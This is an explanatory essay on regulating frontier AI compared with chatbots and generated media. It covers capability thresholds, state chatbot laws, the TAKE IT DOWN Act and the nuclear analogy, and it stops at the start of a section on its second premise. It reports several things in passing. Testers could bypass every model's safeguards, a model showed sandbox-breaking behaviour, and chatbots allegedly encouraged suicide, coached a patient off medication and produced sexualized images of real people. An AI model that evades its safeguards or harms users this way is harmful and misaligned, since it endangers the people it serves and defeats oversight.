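# Should governments regulate frontier AI differently from chatbots and generative media? Capability-based rules, state control and the nuclear comparison

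## What is being regulated: chatbots, generated media, frontier models and AGI

Frontier AI regulation is law that applies to the most capable AI models, or to the companies that build them, because of what the models can do. It makes up a small part of what newspapers call AI law. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The subjects ranged from faked images to biased decision software to rogue AI systems. Journalists have described both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 as landmark AI legislation, though the Colorado act concerns discrimination in automated decisions and SB 53 concerns catastrophes that frontier models might cause. It is hard to discuss whether frontier models need stricter rules of their own until it is clear what the common terms mean.

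### A product, an output, a model and a forecast

A chatbot is a consumer product that converses with people. ChatGPT is the best-known one. Generative media are the images, audio and video that AI systems produce, though the term also covers the tools themselves. The 2023 picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, which was AI-generated, is an example.

Such products run on a model, a very large set of numbers that a developer produces by training on huge quantities of text and other data. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, defines frontier models for American lawmakers as the most advanced and capable models at a given time. They are also general-purpose. The EU's AI Act describes a general-purpose model as "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose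 AI in Regulation*, attribute this breadth to how developers train the models. A language model learns by filling in missing words in ordinary text, and it becomes able to draft contracts and repair programs even though nobody initially trains it to do either.

Official texts have used other names for roughly the same class. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, cites "dual-use foundation models" in a US executive order and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the AI Act, and warns that the phrases are not synonyms. Membership of the class also changes quickly. Sexton's list of seven frontier models in May 2026 included Claude Opus 4.7. By November its developer was using the successor, Opus 4.8, as a weaker fallback for when a newer model's safeguards block a question about hacking.

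AGI and superintelligence are predicted levels of capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary, and superintelligence would far exceed the best human experts. Speaking to US senators in May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus guessed that AGI might take 50 years (Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Three years later, Sexton reported that the major laboratories present their work as a transition to superintelligence. Legislators writing a statute about AGI would have to specify how to recognize it, which they can mostly take for granted with chatbots.

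One case shows the differences. In November 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a single model under two names, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is the same model with looser limits in those fields, for organizations that Anthropic has vetted. Fable answers questions on claude.ai, which is a chatbot. It also runs in Claude Code, a coding agent, meaning software that carries out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. Before the public release, Anthropic's engineers were using the model for software migrations that they say would otherwise have been infeasible. If a user has Fable write a speech and gives the text to a voice-cloning program, the recording is generated media, and it can circulate with no trace of the model that wrote the words.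 A rule for chatbots would cover Fable's use on claude.ai but not the engineers' use of the model before its release.

### A model that finds software flaws

The ability that has caused Anthropic the most trouble is finding security flaws in software, which are programming mistakes that let an intruder into a system. The same search can help an owner repair a flaw or an intruder exploit it.

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic held back an earlier version, Mythos Preview, from the public, fearing that even people without deep technical expertise could use it to find weaknesses in critical systems (The Indian Express, *Why, after warning over Mythos risk, Anthropic has launched a version of it in Claude Fable*). About 150 organizations received it instead, and by June they had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable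 5 model publicly*. That month Anthropic released a public version with safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic may have judged well at each step, but much of the argument about frontier regulation is over whether a company should make these decisions on its own.

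Figures from November 2026 indicate what frontier models could do by then. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that people had already published, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents for eight days to produce a working prototype of an operating system, and that 1,000 Fable agents put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. The model also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told senators that his company's systems could not yet help make new discoveries.

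The dangerous ability extends beyond the newest model. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, rediscovered 81.3 percent of the same vulnerabilities after the company switched off the model's safeguards.

### Where a rule can attach

Use-based regulation governs what people do with AI. Such a law might forbid using a model to break into a computer, or require a bank to assess the risks before letting a model search its own network. Wang and colleagues favor this approach for most purposes. A general-purpose model can write children's stories, legal documents and code, and the hazards of each (unsuitable material, invented precedents, insecure programs) are largely unrelated. These uses share only technical properties of the model, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, which are poor guides to harm. Rules for models therefore tend to be "broad in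 scope, but shallow in substance".

They can also be easy to avoid. Wang and colleagues cite European legislation on genetically modified crops, which covered one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation to induce random mutations, and sold crops that the rules didn't cover but that had similar traits and perhaps equal or greater risks.

The main objection to regulating AI by how it is used is that some dangers are present before anyone uses the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned during training to deceive people. Its users have little chance of detecting this and may be the victims, so placing duties on them would not help. Use-based rules are also not always less burdensome than the alternatives. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required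 impact assessments wherever AI materially affected a person's access to jobs, credit and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill could have covered a small business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

Model-based regulation applies to a model because of its properties, regardless of how people use it. The developer of a flaw-finding model might have to test its hacking ability and keep certain safeguards on for every customer. This puts the burden on a handful of developers rather than on users. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, took this approach and selected models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a system's danger also depends on the software around the model and the computing power available while it works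 on a problem. Many small models running together may accomplish what one large model can.

Even Wang and colleagues accept technical criteria as a last resort, on three conditions: rules about use must be demonstrably impractical, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the technical rule's benefits must exceed its harms. A model that can find serious flaws in widely used software arguably meets the second condition. Whether it meets the first is more debatable, because laws against computer intrusion already exist, though they may not deter attackers whom the police cannot identify or reach.

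Entity-based regulation applies to the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose it as the main approach for frontier AI, and their sample wording would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They argue that a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drug maker. A pill does not usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American law regulates many financial firms as firms. Similarly, thieves might steal a frontier developer's methods, an employee might sabotage its safety systems, and its engineers might use a powerful model internally without releasing it to customers. But a spending test would miss a cheap model from a small company, even if the model was very good at finding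 flaws, and Altman conceded in 2023 that a smaller model could still cause great harm.

### Before harm or after it

Rules can also act before or after harm occurs. Licensing, which forbids an activity until a public authority approves it, acts before, as do compulsory pre-release tests. Penalties and orders to take down content act afterwards. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, has elements of both, as Curl and Rozenshtein observe, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it.

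They think the choice between prevention and liability should depend on the harm. Prevention is worth more where the damage is fast or irreversible, as in an attack on critical infrastructure, which may be over before legal action can begin. But it requires officials to predict what will go wrong, which is difficult for a technology with so many applications, and they may forbid too much. Liability lets society learn from real cases, but only after people have been harmed. Under preventive rules, developers pay for compliance first and pass the expense on to customers, while under liability the victims bear the loss first and then have to sue, perhaps without success. Wang and colleagues note that courts seldom hold the maker of a general tool responsible for what others do with it. Telephone companies, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan over the phone.

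The place and the time of a rule are independent choices. For the flaw-finding model, the combinations might look like this:

| Rule attaches to | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A bank must assess the risks before it runs the model on its own network | Prosecutors charge a person who used the model to break into a hospital's computers |
| Model | Outside experts must test the model's hacking ability before release | The developer pays for damage that inadequate safeguards made possible |
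| Company | The developer must show how it protects its models from theft | A regulator fines the developer for concealing a break-in |

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Most of these options came up at a hearing on AI rules held by a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that cloned his voice. Much of the questioning was about similar harms, such as impersonation, election misinformation and risks to children, and about job losses.

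Altman instead suggested that the government consider licensing and testing models above a capability threshold, such as the ability to help create novel biological agents. He wanted startups and open-source developers left largely alone. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for rules on specific uses, "not regulating the technology itself". Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial. Senator Josh Hawley was wary of creating a new agency because, in his experience, the regulated industry usually ends up controlling the regulator. He asked the witnesses, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more.

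The nuclear comparison came late in the session, from Senator Peter Welch, who wanted an agency. "You don't build a nuclear reactor without getting a license," he said, and the same should go for an AI system, with independent testing. "I think it's a great analogy," Altman replied. (Two years later he told senators that a requirement of prior government approval would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew (2025) reported.)

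Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, distinguishes two meanings of the comparison. Some people mean that humanity has released a great force and faces a defining moment. Hawley used the comparison this way at the start of the hearing, when he wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Others mean that the licenses, inspections and treaties used to govern nuclear technology offer practical lessons. Welch meant this in his remark, which was about a power plant rather than a weapon.

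His analogy combines several questions that can have different answers. The first is whether frontier models differ enough from chatbots and image generators to justify their own rules. If they do, legislators must decide whether to define the threshold by computing power, money or tested ability. They must also decide what to require of developers above it, which could range from publishing a safety plan to handing control to the state. Another question is whether nuclear technology is a good guide to any of these decisions. A person might want strict rules for frontier AI but think reactor licensing is a bad example to follow, or might consider AI as dangerous as the bomb but doubt that inspectors could track it as they track uranium.

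## How governments regulate chatbots and generated media

Governments already regulate consumer AI, mostly through rules that apply to products or images rather than to the underlying model. Any proposal to regulate frontier models more strictly has to start from these rules. In the United States, states have written most of them, and eleven had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). The main federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, covers intimate images, while the European Union and China have focused more on labeling.

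### Notices and crisis protocols

The early state laws concern "companion" chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical assistance. The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the platform available to Californians. If a small company rents a frontier developer's model and gives it a name and a personality, the small company is the operator.

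An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always give this notice and must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires the notice for every user. Under the New York State Senate's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), operators must give it at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and again every three hours. Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will require hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

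Notices are easy to provide, but it is unclear how much they help, since a person can know that a chatbot is software and still depend on it. Crisis protocols require more of operators. In California, operators may not let a chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. They must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line and publish details of the protocol. From July 2027, they must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made in the previous year, and the office will post the figures. New York requires a similar protocol but no reports (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*). Washington also requires operators to look for signs of eating disorders.

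California's figures will show how often an operator's software recognized a crisis, but they will not include the crises it missed, which are the ones families have sued over.

### Rules on how a chatbot may behave with minors

In 2026 California and New York went beyond requiring notices and began to regulate how chatbots are designed. California's SB 1119, signed in September, contains "Adam's Law", named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. The earlier SB 243 protected a minor only if the operator knew the user's age. SB 1119 requires every operator either to determine users' ages or to give everyone the protections meant for children, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026).

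Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, operators that admit children must assess its risks in writing and document how they reduced them. By default, children will be limited to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and will not receive push notifications. The chatbot will also not remember past conversations, with some exceptions for children aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious or discouraging a child from taking breaks. Chatbots already on the market must have a first independent audit by January 2029, and all chatbots covered by the rules must be audited every two years after their first audit. Most of the other duties begin in July 2027.

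New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bars operators from offering minors twelve "unsafe" features. It was signed on October 28, 2026, and takes effect on January 1. It covers almost any general chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, whether or not anyone uses it for company. The banned features include outputs that suggest the chatbot is human or has emotions, outputs framed as its personal opinions, and flattery.

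Several of these terms have no definition. The Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reported that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organization, asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that her essay is excellent and that it prefers the second draft, that might count as both flattery and a personal opinion. The attorney general can issue regulations to settle such cases, but operators have to comply from January even if the regulations aren't ready.

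One provision might work against the law's purpose. It forbids a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Legislators wanted to stop companies from exploiting what children confide, but read literally, the provision would also require the chatbot to disregard a suicidal remark from the day before. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, are suing OpenAI because nobody warned them. They allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

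Age checks raise a privacy problem, because an operator cannot find out who is a child without checking adults too. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier draft of the bill defined a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be a minor, yet required a check of every user. The enacted text kept both provisions but limits the intrusion. Until detailed rules arrive, operators must offer more than one method of checking, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. An adult who refuses every method will still get the children's version.

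### Intimate images and the 48-hour deadline

A "nudify" app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. One programmer can build such an app on a free image model that is years behind the best, so a rule for frontier models would not cover it. The harm to a schoolgirl whose classmates share the picture depends very little on how capable the model is.

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). It also places a duty on platforms, which Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes as websites, apps and services that provide a forum for user-generated content.

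The procedure starts when the victim finds the image and sends the platform a removal request. If the request is valid, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, suggests in *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) that platforms give each request a tracking number. If the platform does not remove the image, the victim can complain to the FTC, which can seek civil penalties. The FTC began enforcing the removal requirement on May 19, 2026, after its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X (FTC, 2026).

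The maker of a nudify app has no removal duty under the act unless the app also hosts what its users post. A victim has to find each site that carries the picture and file a request there. In January 2026, users of X were having its built-in chatbot, Grok, undress women and children in photographs, which showed how badly this process can work at scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The group counted images of people in swimwear and did not examine the prompts, so the total includes some invented people and some who may have consented. X eventually restricted the feature, which did more than individual removal requests could have done.

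The deadline also burdens free speech. A platform risks a penalty for leaving an unlawful image up but very little for taking a lawful one down, so it has a reason to remove whatever people report. Supporters can reply that a platform can restore a picture it removed by mistake, but nobody can undo a publication. This argument is weaker for political material. More than half of the states require disclaimers on deceptive AI-made campaign media or ban its distribution. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal courts have blocked California's and Hawaii's laws because their breadth could deter parody and satire.

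Enforcement varies as much as the duties do:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who can bring a case | Money at stake | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force; reports from July 2027 | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | California Legislature |
| California, Adam's Law | Most duties from July 2027 | Public prosecutors; for some duties, a harmed child or parent | Up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation, or actual damages | National Law Review |
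| New York, 2025 law | In force | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 per day | Morrison Foerster |
| New York, 2026 law | From January 1, 2027 | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages | New York State Senate |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform duty | In force | FTC | $53,088 per violation | FTC |

### Labels and watermarks

Labelling laws are meant to help people recognize generated media before it misleads them. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generating tools to mark the output in a form that other software can detect. It also requires those who publish a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, with a lighter version of this duty for satire and art. The act set both requirements to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving tools already on the market more time to add the marks.

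China's rules, in force since September 2025, require AI-generated media to carry both a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers when they find it, or when a file lacks one but seems to be AI-made. California's AI Transparency Act similarly requires developers of generative models to enable watermarks and records of a file's origin.

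Critics of labels usually object that they are easy to lose or avoid. A screenshot discards the metadata, cropping can remove a visible mark, and someone who runs a free model at home may never add a label. The people most determined to deceive are therefore the least likely to leave a label in place. Defenders can answer that much misleading material is spread by people who meant no harm and never edited the file, and that labels still help platforms sort images even if only half of them keep their labels. That seems right for viral jokes, such as the picture of the pope in a puffer jacket, but much less so for fraud.

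Partial labelling may also make unmarked fakes more believable, because viewers used to labels could assume that a picture without one is genuine. Labels do little for the victims of nudify apps, because classmates may know that the picture is fake and pass it on anyway.

### What the evidence can show about cause

The figures cited most often in arguments over chatbots and suicide come from OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied the first figure to about 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people a week.

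OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to count, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases. Even a small error rate can greatly distort the count. Among 100,000 users, 0.15 percent is 150 people. If the company's method wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who were in no danger, about 100 of those 150 would be false alarms.

Even a perfect count would show only how many people tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. Many presumably had these thoughts before they used it, and some may have told it because they had nobody else to tell. To learn whether the chatbot makes things worse, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and do not use it, or who use different versions.

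The same publication gives better evidence on whether OpenAI can improve its product. Clinicians compared answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm and found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. On an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the share of answers that met the company's own standards rose from 77 to 91 percent between two versions of GPT-5.

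Outside testing a year later produced less favorable results. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, gave ChatGPT for Teens more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In a quarter of cases the chatbot offered no hotline or other resource, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). The results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's because the prompts differed, but OpenAI had launched this version specifically for teenagers.

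Lawsuits supply a different kind of evidence in the form of chat logs. These can show what a chatbot wrote to a particular person, sometimes within hours of a death, but not what the person would have done without it. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI has denied this and attributes the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026).

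No court has decided the question in the best-known cases. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. The companies also agreed in principle to settle cases in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms they did not disclose (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* lists the states). A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it doesn't want a jury to read the transcripts. A San Francisco court is coordinating twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against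 OpenAI* (2026), and a trial may eventually produce findings.

State governments have brought cases that depend less on the cause of any one death. On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states share the same counsel and that their complaints contain large identical passages, so these are not eight independent investigations. Oregon followed in November with a claim for at least $2.035 billion. The state based that sum on the number of children who use ChatGPT or have access to it, so it measures exposure and is a poor guide to how many were injured.

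### Failures that regulators can learn from

Ordinary consumer regulation suits most of these harms. The victim is usually identifiable and can complain, or their family can sue. Incidents are frequent enough for patterns to emerge. The failure is visible in a transcript or picture that a court can examine without understanding how the model works. Companies can also change a product after release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 and X did with Grok. Legislators can therefore begin with modest rules and tighten them as cases accumulate, which is roughly what California did between SB 243 and Adam's Law.

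Some harms do not fit this description. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan, without a doctor's approval, for her to stop her medication. OpenAI removed the model from its consumer app on February 13, the day after she reportedly died, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The allegations are unproven. If they are true, the withdrawal may have protected other users, but it came too late for her. Intimate images pose a similar problem on a smaller scale, because strangers can easily save them within 48 hours.

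The victim is not always a user. The lawsuits against OpenAI include one over a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and then himself, and Oregon's complaint refers to a school shooting in British Columbia in which six people died. Sometimes there is no particular victim. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a "liar's dividend", which removal requests cannot address: once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

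Correcting a product after release can still prevent many harms, because these deaths and images occur one at a time, but it does not help the early victims. California's legislators evidently wanted to keep children from being among those victims, so Adam's Law requires a risk assessment before children can use a chatbot. Consumer AI law therefore already includes duties that apply before release, and a case for stricter frontier rules cannot rest on the claim that ordinary products face only penalties after harm occurs.

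## The argument that rules should tighten as capability grows

Supporters of stricter frontier rules usually argue that as models become more capable, the worst accident or misuse becomes more serious, so developers' legal duties should increase accordingly. Chatbots and image tools would stay under ordinary law, and strict duties would begin only above a high threshold. Frontier developers were among the first to propose this approach.

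### OpenAI's statements and the three problems

Sam Altman and two other founders of OpenAI made a version of this argument in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published six days after the Senate hearing of May 2023. They proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The authority would oversee every project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict releases. Below that level, companies and open-source projects could develop models without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The founders placed the systems of 2023 below the threshold because they judged the risks similar to those of other internet technologies. They also warned that applying the same standards to much weaker systems would take attention away from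 the dangerous ones.

Two and a half years later, OpenAI drew a similar distinction in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which contrasts two schools of thought. One sees AI as a "normal technology", a phrase associated with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and holds that society has time to adapt and that the usual tools of public policy work. The other holds that superintelligence will develop and spread at a speed humanity has not seen before. OpenAI wants public oversight "commensurate with capabilities". It considers models at about the level of late 2025 to be normal technology, so it thinks most developers and almost all uses should face minimal new burdens. For superintelligence, it doubts that typical regulation could do much and suggests working closely with the executive branches of several governments. The 2025 text does not mention licenses,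 audits or an international inspectorate.

Both times, the strict rules would have applied only to models more capable than those OpenAI was then selling, even though by 2025 the company thought its systems were closer to 80 percent than 20 percent of the way to an AI researcher. A company clearly benefits from a threshold that its current products don't reach. The principle may still be sound, but it imposes no obligations until someone sets the threshold.

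*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) develops the argument more fully. Its 24 contributors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, did not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper defines frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and it identifies three problems that set them apart from most other software.

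Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can emerge suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users also discover abilities after release. They found, for instance, that a model solves problems better if they tell it to reason step by step. Customers can also train a model further or connect it to new tools, so an official who tests it on release day may be testing a weaker system than the one people will use a year later.

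Safeguards are also unreliable. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but some users find ways around the refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, could still bypass the protections of every system it had tested by late 2025. The time its testers needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That is a large improvement, but a delay of several hours would not stop a determined attacker.

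The last problem is proliferation. Training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can afford to misuse a model than to build one. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Within a week, users had posted copies on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o from its app because the weights were on its own computers, but a developer can't withdraw copies that other people have already downloaded.

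### Five premises

These statements and the later debate yield an argument with five premises:

1. The worst harm that the most capable models could cause is far larger than the worst harm from consumer tools, and part of it would be irreversible.
2. Liability can neither deter nor repair harm that is larger than the company responsible.
3. Harm can arise before release, through internal use, testing or theft, where rules for products do not reach.
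4. Competition keeps developers from restraining themselves enough.
5. Few developers would fall under the stricter rules, so the cost to everyone else would be small.

The conclusion is that governments should place duties on frontier developers before harm occurs and make them stricter as capability grows. The argument depends mostly on the claim about the size of the harm. If the worst case were a loss of a few billion dollars, a large company could pay for it and ordinary law might be enough. The claim about cost matters less, because someone who thought the danger great enough could accept an expensive rule.

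### Premise 1: the size of the worst harm

The fear about frontier models is that a single failure could harm thousands or millions of people at once, far more than a fake nude or a death linked to a chatbot. An attacker might, for example, use a model to shut down a power grid or make a pathogen. An electricity company can restore power within days, but nobody can undo deaths or recall a dangerous model once it has spread.

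The best measurements concern hacking. In December 2026 AISI published results from a simulated company network. Unlike its earlier tests, this one contained no deliberate weakness for models to find, and the institute gave the models a goal without telling them how to reach it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports 11 successful runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test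 in five hours*. The wrong prediction supports Anderljung and colleagues' point about unexpected abilities, since it came from specialists in testing such models.

A real attack would have been harder because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

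Abilities of this kind are growing quickly. In April 2026 British ministers cited AISI measurements showing that frontier hacking ability was doubling about every four months, compared with every eight months earlier, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. METR, which evaluates AI models, uses a broader measure called the "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. Time horizons were about one hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a 27-hour task may be harmless,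 so the trend indicates how much work a model can do alone rather than how dangerous it is.

Hackers already use AI in real attacks. On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October (Skinner 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI used the term "super intelligence" in its notice because an executive order prescribes it for AI in general. An earlier FBI notice described an AI tool called Artex that can take an attacker from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. It also cited an attack on a South Korean financial institution that reportedly exposed the data of about 67,000 people (Habertürk, *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı*). American officials suspect that hackers linked to China used Artex to enter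 systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department, but US agencies have not publicly confirmed this and China denies it (Hindustan Times, *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*).

The NCSC describes the same months less dramatically. It saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks after September, but the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. AI made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Recorded losses are large but survivable. Malicious cyber activity of all kinds costs British organizations almost $20 billion a year, and a 2025 attack cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover more than $260 million, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. The NCSC expects AI attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028,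 mostly using existing techniques on a larger scale.

The evidence on biology is more mixed. AISI found that AI systems outperform researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices used either AI models or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that resemble steps in handling viruses. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance. Few people in either group finished, so the trial could have missed a real effect, and models have improved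 greatly since then. Still, it suggests that beginners do not easily gain laboratory skill from a model's knowledge.

No AI catastrophe had occurred by December 2026. How reassuring this is depends on the size of the risk being considered. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 50 percent a year, the chance of going three years without one would have been one in eight, so the record is evidence against a risk that high. At 1 percent a year, the chance would have been 97 percent, almost the same as if there were no risk at all. Most of this period also came before models had the abilities that worry people most.

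Skeptics can fairly object that the worst case is a forecast. Taking over a test network is many steps short of cutting off a country's electricity, and defenders can use the same models to repair their systems. The evidence shows that dangerous abilities exist and are growing, but not how likely they are to cause harm on the scale that the argument requires.

### Premise 2: harm larger than the company

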